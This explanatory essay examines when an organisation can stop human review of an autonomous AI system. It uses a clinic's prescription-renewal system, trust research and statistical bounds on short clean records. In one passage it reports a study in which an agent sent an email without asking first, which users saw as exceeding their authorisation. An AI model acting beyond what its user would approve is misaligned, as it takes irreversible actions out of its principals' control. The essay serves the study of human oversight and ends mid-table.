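# Trusting autonomous AI decision-makers on the evidence of a short record

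## The decision to let a system act unwatched

An autonomous AI system makes decisions that take effect without a person approving each one. Medicine already has a few such systems. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* notes that the usual precedent is the automated diabetic eye exam, in which software reads images of the retina and gives the result itself. Organisations that adopt an autonomous system commonly have people check its decisions for a while. If the checks find few problems, someone must decide whether checking can stop.

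Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to handle requests to renew blood-pressure medicines. The system reads the patient's file and renews the prescription, refuses it or passes the request to a doctor. A pharmacist checks every decision before it takes effect. After 300 requests she has found nothing to correct, and the manager asks whether she can go back to her other work. Her checks cost money and make patients wait, but without them nobody will catch the next bad renewal before a patient takes the pills. A regulator faces much the same choice when a company wants to remove the safety driver from a test car, and so does a firm deciding whether a person must still approve each purchase its software agent makes. Utah has faced it in a pilot of AI prescription renewals.

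### Case, failure, record and operating conditions

Each request to the clinic is a case, or what reliability engineers call a demand: one occasion on which the system must decide. A failure is a decision that breaches a standard set before counting began, such as renewing a prescription for a patient whose last kidney test is more than a year old. The standard is set first because a pharmacist who decides afterwards what counts as a mistake will find it easy to excuse an occasional lapse in a good run.

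The British driving test has a standard of this sort. *Car driving test*, the UK government's guide to test results, gives the pass mark as no more than 15 driving faults and no serious or dangerous faults. The result also shows whether the examiner had to step in to avoid an incident. The clinic needs a similar rule, under which a dangerous renewal counts as a failure by the system even if the pharmacist stops it before the patient is harmed.

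The record is the set of decisions that someone has observed and judged, of which there are 300 here. It excludes any decisions that the pharmacist approved without reading. Operating conditions are the kinds of case, user, place and software version for which the clinic makes a claim about the system. If all 300 requests came from adults with stable blood pressure, at one site, under one version of the software, then "the system renews prescriptions safely" is a claim only about those patients, that site and that version. It does not cover a pregnant patient, or any patient after a software update.

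### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust here means willingness to let a system decide when its errors could harm you and you cannot check every decision. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that is the starting point for much later work, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) uses an older definition from organisational psychology, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, and applies it to doctors who supervise trainees. This older definition is closer to what the clinic has to decide.

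On either definition, trust differs from reliance, which is the act of leaving the decision to the system. People can rely on something without trusting it. Holzhausen and colleagues point out that a supervisor may hand an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee because nobody else is around. A clinic short of pharmacists could drop its reviews for the same reason, and its reliance would not show that anyone there thinks well of the system. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and reported that it is persistently confused with appropriate reliance.

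Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs the task, whatever anyone believes about it. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness on each task. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds trustworthiness, and distrust when it falls short. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. They also describe distrust among operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

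Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A manager who trusts a mediocre system about as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. The pharmacist might trust the system with renewals but not with dose changes, or trust the version she reviewed but suspend that trust when the supplier replaces it.

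On their account, three kinds of information can support trust. Performance is what the system does and has done, and the 300 decisions are evidence of it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Logs showing that it opened the kidney results before every renewal would be evidence of process. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. Purpose would count against trusting a system that was built to answer patients' questions and later used to renew their prescriptions, even if its record was clean.

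A short record shows how a system has performed, and little else. Lee and See report that trust is fragile when it has only one support and tends to hold steady when it has several. Their finding is about people's attitudes, but a similar point applies to evidence. If the clinic knows the system's results but not how it reached them, it has little basis for predicting what will happen with a patient unlike the first 300. Evidence of how a system works has also become harder to get since Lee and See wrote in 2004. An operator could hope to understand a pump controller's algorithm, but nobody wrote down the workings of a large language model as rules that a pharmacist could read.

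### Advising and deciding

While the pharmacist approves each renewal, the system is in effect an adviser, and her record is of its advice. Once renewals no longer need her approval, the same output becomes a decision.

Letting an AI system act unwatched matters in law and professional ethics. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, describes an AI recommendation as evidence for the clinician to interpret and says it cannot take over the clinician's duty of care. Without the clinician, nobody at the point of decision holds that duty. Many in medicine would keep the clinician involved. *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design* (2025) found no consensus in the literature that conversational health systems can do clinical work without human oversight. The American College of Physicians wants AI to keep to a supportive role. *Will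 Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA article reposted by the venture-capital firm Khosla Ventures, quotes that position and rejects it. A bill in the US Congress would let AI systems prescribe without human sign-off, as Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) describe in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. They think independent practice "may still be a stretch".

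Outside medicine, the same step separates a chatbot from an agent. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) study assistants that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. They warn that greater autonomy leaves more room for accidents when an instruction is badly specified or misread. A chatbot that misreads a request only produces a strange answer, which the user can ignore.

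Letting a system act unwatched also changes what people can learn about it. Lee and See observe that people can watch a system that gathers information even when they are not using it, but can watch a system that carries out actions only while they rely on it. The clinic can check its system's decisions before they take effect, since a proposed renewal can stay on a screen until someone reads it. But a safety driver who takes the wheel at a junction never learns what the car would have done. After review ends, failures reach the record only if someone looks for them.

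A system meant only to advise can end up making the decisions without anyone choosing that. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who monitored highly reliable automation alongside other tasks missed many of its failures, while people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern as novices. If the pharmacist gave her 300 approvals between phone calls, the system may in effect have made some of those decisions itself, and the manager should find out whether that happened before counting the approvals as evidence.

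### Why a new doctor or driver needs so little watching

People are allowed to act alone on what looks like less evidence than 300 faultless decisions. A candidate in the British practical driving test drives for around 40 minutes, according to the government's *What happens during the test*, and those who pass may then drive alone for decades. If 40 minutes is enough for a teenager, the longer record might seem ample for a machine. Henry Liu draws a version of this parallel in Fortune's *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test* (2024), though he grants that no test would prevent every crash.

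The parallel with a driving test is weak because the test provides only a small part of the evidence that someone can drive safely. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *A driver test for self driving cars* (2016) that a driving test does not come close to showing maturity, which includes noticing that something is wrong, bringing a failing car to a safe stop and improvising when something odd happens. Society checks for maturity indirectly, through a minimum age. The examiner also knows a great deal about people before the test starts, for instance that they do not want to crash and that someone who stops for a red light in the rain will stop for one in sunshine, so forty minutes is enough to find out the rest.

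We lack the background knowledge about AI systems that we have about people. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (2026) warns that a model may pass examination questions and still fail when it meets local protocols or incomplete information. A human candidate's pass would be fair evidence that they could handle both. Koopman also thought the autonomous driving systems of 2016 were especially bad at detecting when they did not know what was going on. Today's systems may do better, but we can't tell from a test that doesn't check for this.

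Doctors get more scrutiny than drivers, mostly before they practise alone. Medical educators divide clinical work into units, and a supervisor can hand each one to a trainee at one of five levels of decreasing supervision. *Entrustable Professional Activities in final year undergraduate medical training* explains that final-year students in Germany should at best work under indirect supervision, or by the end of the year unsupervised with a senior doctor at a distance. The level depends on the patient as well as the trainee. Holzhausen and colleagues give the example of a student taking a history from a 29-year-old with a cough, and ask whether the supervisor would still stay out of the room if the patient were 49 and also had chest pain.

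They also distinguish presumptive trust, which rests on credentials alone, from initial trust, which rests on a first impression, and grounded trust, which comes from long contact. A newly qualified doctor at a new hospital starts on presumptive trust. Lee and See likewise observe that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, usually without knowing the individual. Supervisors who have contact with a trainee look for more than skill. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, which gives guidance on training medical physicists, covers whether the trainee reports results honestly, admits mistakes and knows when to seek help. A trainee who stops and calls someone is safe at a level of skill that would otherwise be alarming.

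Credentials can overstate how competent someone is. *Development and consensus of entrustable professional activities for final-year medical students* notes that new doctors often fall short of what senior staff expect, and treats this gap as a threat to patients. Two other safeguards limit the harm: colleagues would notice a doctor's failings, and the doctor could be sanctioned for them.

An AI system starts with few of these supports, but institutions could build some of them. Bressman and his co-authors propose licensing clinical AI much as the United States licenses clinicians. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* sets out the two schemes side by side. Most of the right-hand column below comes from their proposal.

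| Support | New doctor or driver | AI system on arrival | What institutions could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known human makeup | Examiners know how people reason, tire and panic | Absent; errors may follow no human pattern | No equivalent; testing on unusual cases replaces part of it |
| Long training | Lessons, or an accredited degree and supervised practice | Extensive, but the buyer rarely knows what it covered | Set examinations, then a supervised pilot in designated centres |
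| Licence | States what the holder may do | Often none for the task in question | A licence that names functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
| Colleagues who would notice | Present in the course of ordinary work | Nobody, once review ends | A hospital committee that tracks results and can switch the system off |
| Exposure to sanction | Fines, suspension, loss of livelihood | The system has nothing to lose | Suspension of the product; liability for developers, hospitals or clinicians |

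The items in the first and last rows are the hardest to replace. A doctor who fears for her licence takes care before anything has gone wrong. Lee and See point out that people adjust their conduct to how others see them, and that trust between a person and a machine lacks this symmetry. *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility*, a 2026 review, gives the lack of legal accountability as one reason AI systems cannot supervise trainees. Suspending a product hurts its maker, and that risk may lead the maker to test more carefully, but the pressure acts while people are building and updating the system and is absent when the system opens a patient's file.

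The table leaves out another difference between doctors and AI systems. Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, stress that clinical AI changes as updates arrive and settings shift. An AI system may therefore be a different system a month after it qualifies, which isn't true of a doctor. The licensing proposal includes an annual retest, but if that were the only check, a frequently updated product would run for months in versions no examiner had seen.

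The comparison sometimes favours the system. A clinic can run a fixed version of its system on thousands of old requests before it handles a live one, which nobody can do with a junior doctor. But a flaw in the software is present at every site that runs it, whereas a junior doctor's bad habit is limited to one doctor.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about trusting AI often fail to separate why people trust a system, when they are entitled to, and what institutions could add. Lee and See distinguish the first two. They write that models of trust as a calculation of risks and benefits are useful for evaluating how much trust a situation deserves, but may not describe how trust develops, since much of it comes from emotion and rules of thumb.

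Recent evidence on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, also suggests that trust depends on more than competence. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed users in China and the United States, with 1,546 responses in one stage of the analysis and 1,426 in the next. They found four dimensions of trust, which were competence, affective trust, perceived benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. They also cite research showing that trust in familiar technology, such as a phone or a search engine, can carry over to a new system before the user has tried it. These findings help to explain why a patient might welcome the clinic's system, but they give the manager no reason to think that the next renewal will be correct.

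Whether he is entitled to stop the reviews depends on what 300 clean cases show, whether future requests will resemble them, and what else he knows about the system. Philosophers' accounts of justified trust are relevant to the last of these. The system's popularity with staff and patients is irrelevant. The shorter trial that the clinic's newest doctor completed before starting work is also irrelevant, because the doctor had supports that the system may lack.

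Institutions can influence the decision to let a system act unwatched in several ways. An examination before deployment produces evidence about trustworthiness and may keep out poor systems. A committee that tracks results notices failures sooner. Compensation pays the injured patient and may make the manager more willing to send the pharmacist back to her other work, but it does not change how many mistakes the system makes.

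## How people form trust from a few observed cases

The clinic's manager has 300 watched renewals and has to form a view, with or without statistics, about the ones nobody will watch. Researchers have mostly measured people's beliefs about trustworthiness by asking them, before and after they see a system work, how likely it is to succeed. A few experiments also recorded whether people then handed work to the system, which is closer to the manager's decision.

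### Generalising from a single answer

People who see a language model get one question right or wrong change their expectations about some other questions but not others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

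To measure the function, they asked members of an online research panel to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. Each participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and covered academic subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. They collected 18,972 such judgements.

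For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to look for pairs that would change minds, so the collection contains more revisions than ordinary use would produce. The revisions followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn. It scored 0.81 at identifying the pairs that changed minds, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A rule that used only whether the earlier answer was correct scored 0.60.

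BERT predicts that a wrong answer in chemistry is likely to change what people expect on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom does not change what they expect in arithmetic. On average, the predicted chance that people revise their expectations is 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seems to matter. A right answer to a simple question about colours does little for people's confidence on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer to the same simple question is more likely to change their minds.

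Much of the way people generalize from a few cases is sensible, and it would work well if models failed where people expect them to. Participants who saw a model correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it would answer a basic arithmetic question correctly. Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, got the economics right but the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

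A more capable model can lead to more errors if users misjudge what it can do. Vafa and his co-authors imagine two models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The second also answers multivariable calculus questions correctly, but not single-variable ones, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. A user who correctly sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors, while a user who decides that the second "can do maths" also gives it single-variable calculus and gets errors there.

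They then looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT's estimates as a stand-in for people's beliefs. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, when misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally. That weighting suits someone who will use a model if it seems more than 50% likely to be right. For someone who demands 99%, confidence in a wrong answer counts 99 times as heavily as doubt about a right one. At that threshold, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first at 0.392. This is weak evidence for a reversal, because the gap is small, the beliefs are simulated, and GPT-4 still led at a threshold of 90%. Still, it is reasonable to worry that a capable system gives people more good answers to overgeneralize from. That worry applies to the clinic, which would surely want a threshold above 90%.

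### Judging a machine by what people find hard

People assume that a pharmacist who can work out how seven medicines interact can also read a date. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people make the same inference about AI, even though an AI that succeeds at a hard task may fail at an easy one. They call this human projection.

One model of how people form this trust starts from the way examiners score pupils. It gives each agent one level of ability and each task one level of difficulty, so a success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, and a failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. People project when they rank tasks for the AI by how hard humans find them. The difficulty that a person perceives for the AI is λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for the AI), where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for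 complete projection.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. Adults recruited online attempted the problems, and each problem's difficulty for humans was measured by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got about 82% of the problems right. It failed roughly one in five, whether people found the problems easy or hard.

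Then 911 participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on particular problems, and another 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. Those judging ChatGPT gave it an 80% chance of success on average, which was nearly right. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. Participants then saw one result on a different problem. A success raised expectations more if people found that problem hard, and a failure lowered them more if people found it easy, although difficulty mattered less than half as much after failures as after successes.

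A longer record does not reliably correct this. In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the harder ones. The researchers presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if they were being typed. By the end, 34% of this group were giving the AI every problem, compared with 15% of the 58 participants who were shown the same AI as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 55% found the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

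These groups are small. In an earlier sample of 309 people, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often, apparently because they had misjudged which problems were harder for people. Participants also had little reason to think hard, since giving all of the final 20 problems to the AI would have lowered their score by only about 1.2 correct answers.

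The theory behind the experiment predicts the all-or-nothing pattern. Someone who projects completely can't settle on using the AI for only one kind of task, because good results there lead them to infer high ability and expect good results elsewhere. Refusing the AI altogether is stable because people who never use it see no results that could correct their low opinion.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions on the website ParentData.org. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. The researchers took such errors from real conversations and paired answers that parents rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. In their example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. One answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and the other recommends a brand of baby food.

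The researchers showed the reasonable errors to 451 current or expectant parents and the unreasonable ones to 454. Belief in Dewey's performance fell 80% more in the group that saw the unreasonable errors, and trust fell 75% more. Parents could choose a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 39% of the group that saw the unreasonable errors and 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second (about 15 people).

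Dreyfuss and Raux treat the stronger reaction as a mistake, since Dewey was accurate overall and neither answer helped the parent. That seems right for a chatbot whose worst answers are obvious and harmless. In the clinic, a bizarre error might deserve extra attention because it shows that the system can fail where a pharmacist would not think to look. It would still be wrong to conclude that the system is bad at everything. Plausible errors are dangerous too, because a tired reviewer may approve them.

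The scores of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama-2 in these experiments are out of date. The findings about people are more likely to hold for current systems, though Vafa and colleagues note that this may change as people understand language models better.

### How trust moves from one task to another

If the renewals go well, the manager may want the system to handle dose changes too. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied how trust carries over from one task to another. The study had 32 participants and used a household robot, which fetched objects or crossed a room, and a self-driving car in virtual reality. Participants first sorted the tasks into easier and harder ones. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot with three tasks, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and rated their trust again.

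Trust spread mainly to similar tasks. For the household robot, people's ratings for the task they had watched differed by an average of 0.28 points from their ratings for another task in the same category, and by 1.78 points from their ratings for a task in the other category. Even in the other category, two demonstrations shifted ratings somewhat.

Trust also carried over more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving simulator, after a success, the gap in trust between the old task and the new one was 1.25 points when the new task seemed easier and 2.43 when it seemed harder. Soh and his co-authors report the same pattern for the household robot, but the averages they print show the opposite and look transposed. Distrust may carry over more readily to harder tasks, but the results were inconclusive.

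On this evidence, the manager would probably hesitate over dose changes, which look harder than renewals. He might hesitate less over a job that looks easier, such as answering patients' questions about their pills, even if nobody had watched the system do it. People who project in this way don't check whether the job is also easier for the system.

In a later study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people made 7,200 decisions with a simulated assistant that checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images. The researchers scripted its outputs to set its accuracy on each task separately. Participants carried part of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

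Jobs that run on the same model may share its strengths and weaknesses, so the researchers' expectation that a rational user would reset trust for each new job is too strict as a general rule. Soh and colleagues even built one of their models of trust transfer as Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. Users err when they assume that the jobs are related without checking.

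Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. For example, someone who starts out as confident as if they had seen eight successes and two failures expects an 80% success rate. Ten straight successes should raise that estimate to 90% (18 out of 20), but with half the revision it rises only to 85%. Slow revision protects against overreacting to a lucky run, but it also makes a mistaken first impression last longer. A manager who was impressed by a sales demonstration could remain partly optimistic through a poor first month.

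Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they accepted its output. The role of their self-confidence is less clear. Biswas and colleagues write in their abstract that self-confidence reduced reliance when these beliefs stayed the same, but in their introduction that it did not predict delegation once they controlled for these beliefs.

People's willingness to let an agent act depends on more than whether they believe it is competent. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer-science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from the user's own machine. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students' trust averaged 3.10 for writing and sending an email to a professor, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before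 acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task.

One of the other four tasks was to check that coursework was ready to submit. The researchers had classed it as the highest-stakes task, but it did not produce the same reaction, perhaps because students could look at the answer before acting on it, whereas the email went to someone else and nobody could take it back. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking. One student had told the agent to send it and still thought it should have stopped for a review. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that an agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even when it did the job well.

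The study had only twenty students, and the email differed from the other tasks in several ways at once, as the researchers acknowledge. The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the message. To reconcile their result with the carry-over that Biswas found, Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry their expectations about an agent's competence from task to task, while the freedom they want to give it depends on the task. If so, a good record should make the manager more confident in the system without making him equally willing to use it for every task. A prescription renewal is more like the email than the coursework check, since nobody can undo it once the patient has taken the pills.

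### What one visible error costs

Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, an effect called algorithm aversion. Biswas and colleagues describe it as a sharp loss of trust after a few visible errors. They say the loss is larger than Bayes' rule would suggest and can lead people to reject an algorithm that is better than the alternative.

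Projection explains part of this. Software sometimes fails at things any competent person can do, and people take such failures as a sign of general incompetence. But projection alone does not explain why people respond more harshly to software than to a person for the same mistake, because it implies that they judge both by the same scale. High expectations might explain the difference. In the mathematics experiment, 43% of predictions about ChatGPT put its chance of success at exactly 100%, against 14% of predictions about people. Anyone who is certain of success has to change their mind at the first failure. People can also usually find a familiar explanation for a pharmacist's mistake, such as an interruption by a phone call, but often can't for the software's.

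Later studies, including one by Logg and colleagues in 2019, found the reverse, a preference for algorithms known as algorithm appreciation. Dreyfuss and Raux think projection could help explain the conflicting results, since it can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic about a system, depending on what they have seen. Timing may also matter, because people may prefer an algorithm until they see it fail. Before seeing any results, Dreyfuss and Raux's participants gave ChatGPT an average 80% chance of success and a random person 64%.

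After a clean record of 300 cases, the manager would then be at the point where people tend to overrate machines, and the first bad renewal could make him underrate this one. Such a swing seems to conflict with the finding that people revise their beliefs at half speed. Both can be true if people barely react to most results but react strongly to a few striking ones. This explanation fits the findings that many pairs of questions changed nobody's mind and that wrong answers had extra influence.

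### When one system's failure counts against another

The manager's opinion may also depend on software that his clinic doesn't use. Biswas and colleagues cite two experiments on this kind of spillover. Richardson and colleagues had people work with several algorithms on prediction tasks and found a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli and colleagues studied moral judgement. Participants who saw one AI behave harmfully in a simulated task extended their distrust and moral concern to AI systems in general. This spillover was weaker when a human behaved badly and participants judged people in general.

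Judging one system by another is sometimes reasonable. Two products that run on the same model may share a flaw, so a failure in one is a reason to examine the other. The participants in the "one bad apple" experiment had no such reason. A manager who hears that a hospital's scheduling software has double-booked its operating theatres learns almost nothing about his own system for renewing prescriptions, though he may well trust it less.

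### What users do as they gain experience

Experiments like these cover only people's first hour or so with a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows real users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for longer. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they see it going wrong. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full automatic approval, and by 750 sessions more than 40% did. More experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

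In one study, the rate at which users interrupted the AI nearly doubled with experience, though experienced users still let about 91 turns in 100 run without interruption. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change of method, from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, made less of the increase, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

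Either learning or complacency could produce these figures. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, so the switch to automatic approval would by itself raise the number of interruptions, even if users were no more vigilant. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who found the agent worth keeping, and Anthropic notes that they may be giving it harder tasks. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many errors got past new and experienced users, which Anthropic does not report.

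Some of the company's other figures support the learning explanation. In sessions run by its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff may have learned when they didn't need to intervene. But the product also changed over those months, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

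In agents that other companies built on Claude, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Whatever the cause, a record built this way would contain the least checking on the hardest tasks.

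The data are consistent with learning but do not rule out complacency. Some complacency would be unsurprising, because people often stop noticing the failures of reliable automation. Anthropic, which sells the agent, concludes that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It also cautions that software is unusually easy to test before release. Prescription renewals take as much expertise to check as to produce, and Anthropic says the shift may be slower or take another form in work like that.

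### Errors to expect from someone judging a short record

Someone who judges a short record by instinct is likely to make some of these mistakes:

- Assuming that a system which handled the cases people find hard will also handle the ones they find easy.
- Extending trust to a new task because it looks similar or simpler, without watching the system do it.
- Holding on to a first impression, or an opinion formed on another task, after the results have begun to contradict it.
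- Writing off a good system after one bizarre error, while excusing a plausible error that did the same harm.
- Handing over everything or nothing, when the record supports handing over some kinds of case.
- Marking a system down because an unrelated one failed.
- Taking a long habit of not intervening as evidence that there was nothing to catch.

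## How much a short record proves

A clean record limits how high a system's failure rate can plausibly be, and more cases lower that limit. Suppose the clinic's manager asks the pharmacist how she reviewed the 300 renewals, and she admits that she approved 50 of them without reading them. Those 50 don't count as evidence, which leaves 250 cases with no failures.

### The bound from a clean run

Let q be the fraction of requests on which the system fails. It gets one request right with probability 1 − q, and 250 in a row right with probability (1 − q)^250. If q were 5%, a clean run of 250 would happen about three times in a million, so the manager can dismiss that possibility. If q were 0.1%, a clean run would happen 78% of the time, so the record can't rule it out. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time. Setting (1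 − q)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the upper limit:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so 3/n approximates the limit well enough for most purposes. For 250 cases the limit is 1.2%, or about 12 bad renewals in every 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record is compatible with any rate up to the limit.

That may be too many for a clinic that hands out medicines. To support a claim that the system fails less than once in 10,000 requests, the manager needs about 30,000 clean cases. Supporting a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many clean cases, as the table shows for a clinic that handles 300 requests a month.

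| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean cases needed | Time at 300 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 830 years |

These figures assume no failures. If the pharmacist had found one among the 250, the limit would be about 1.9% instead of 1.2%.

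As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95% confidence" that the failure rate is below 1.2% means that if the rate were above that limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below 1.2%. To put a probability on the rate itself, the manager needs some view of the system from before the record began.

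### What the bound takes for granted

The calculation multiplies 1 − q by itself 250 times. This is valid only if the failure rate stays constant and the cases are independent, meaning that success on one request does not change the chance of success on the next. It also assumes that the pharmacist would have recognised any failure she saw.

In practice, outcomes are often not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. An error can also corrupt a program's internal state and cause it to keep failing. In the clinic, repeated requests are the more likely problem. If the 250 requests came from 50 patients who each asked five times, and the system handles all of a patient's requests alike, the pharmacist has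 in effect watched only 50 cases, and the limit rises to 5.8%.

Salako and Zhao find that when there is doubt about whether cases are independent, a system with no failures sometimes earns less confidence than one with a few. This is possibly because an unbroken run can mean either that the system is good or that the cases are all alike, while a few scattered failures show that the cases vary. They also find that the usual assumption of independence is sometimes harmless. The manager can reduce the problem by counting patients as well as requests.

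The failure rate won't stay constant if the supplier updates the software or the clinic starts taking different patients. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate for cars only as an approximation. One argument for this approximation is that a simple backup system that can stop the car safely may keep the overall rate steady while engineers retrain the driving software.

The bound is weaker if some failures go unnoticed. If the pharmacist notices only half of all bad renewals, 250 cases with no noticed failures limit the rate of noticed failures to 1.2%, so the limit on the real rate is 2.4%. The manager could estimate the pharmacist's detection rate by slipping some known bad renewals into the queue.

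### Adding what was known beforehand

The bound uses only the record. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the record with prior confidence, which is the probability someone gives to a claim about the system before taking the record into account. The method needs only a partial statement of that confidence and gives the worst conclusion consistent with it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, set out a general version and credit the simple case below to Strigini and Povyakalo (2013).

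1. Before looking at the record, the manager gives a probability p to the claim that the system never fails under the clinic's operating conditions. With probability 1 − p it does fail sometimes, at an unknown rate q.
2. A system that never fails is certain to produce n clean cases, and one that fails at rate q does so with probability (1 − q)^n. The overall chance of n clean cases is therefore p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n.
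3. By the same reasoning, the chance of n clean cases followed by m more is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n+m).
4. Dividing the chance in step 3 by the chance in step 2 gives the probability that the next m cases will be clean, given that the last n were:

   [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n]

5. Nobody knows q, so the manager uses whichever value makes this probability smallest. The result is a guaranteed minimum.

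The most damaging value of q is an intermediate one, low enough for the system to have survived the review but high enough for it to fail soon afterwards. A system that fails very rarely will probably get through the next m cases too. The record is strong evidence against frequent failure, because a system that fails often would almost certainly have failed already.

With p = 0.5 and 250 clean requests so far, the worst q for the next 250 is about 0.35%, or one failure in 284 requests. A system with that failure rate has a 41% chance of handling 250 requests without a failure and a 17% chance of handling 500. Step 2 then gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.71, and step 3 gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.59. The guarantee is therefore 0.59 / 0.71, or about 0.83. The other guarantees in the table are calculated the same way.

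| Prior confidence that the system never fails | Next 25 cases clean | Next 250 clean | Next 2,500 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
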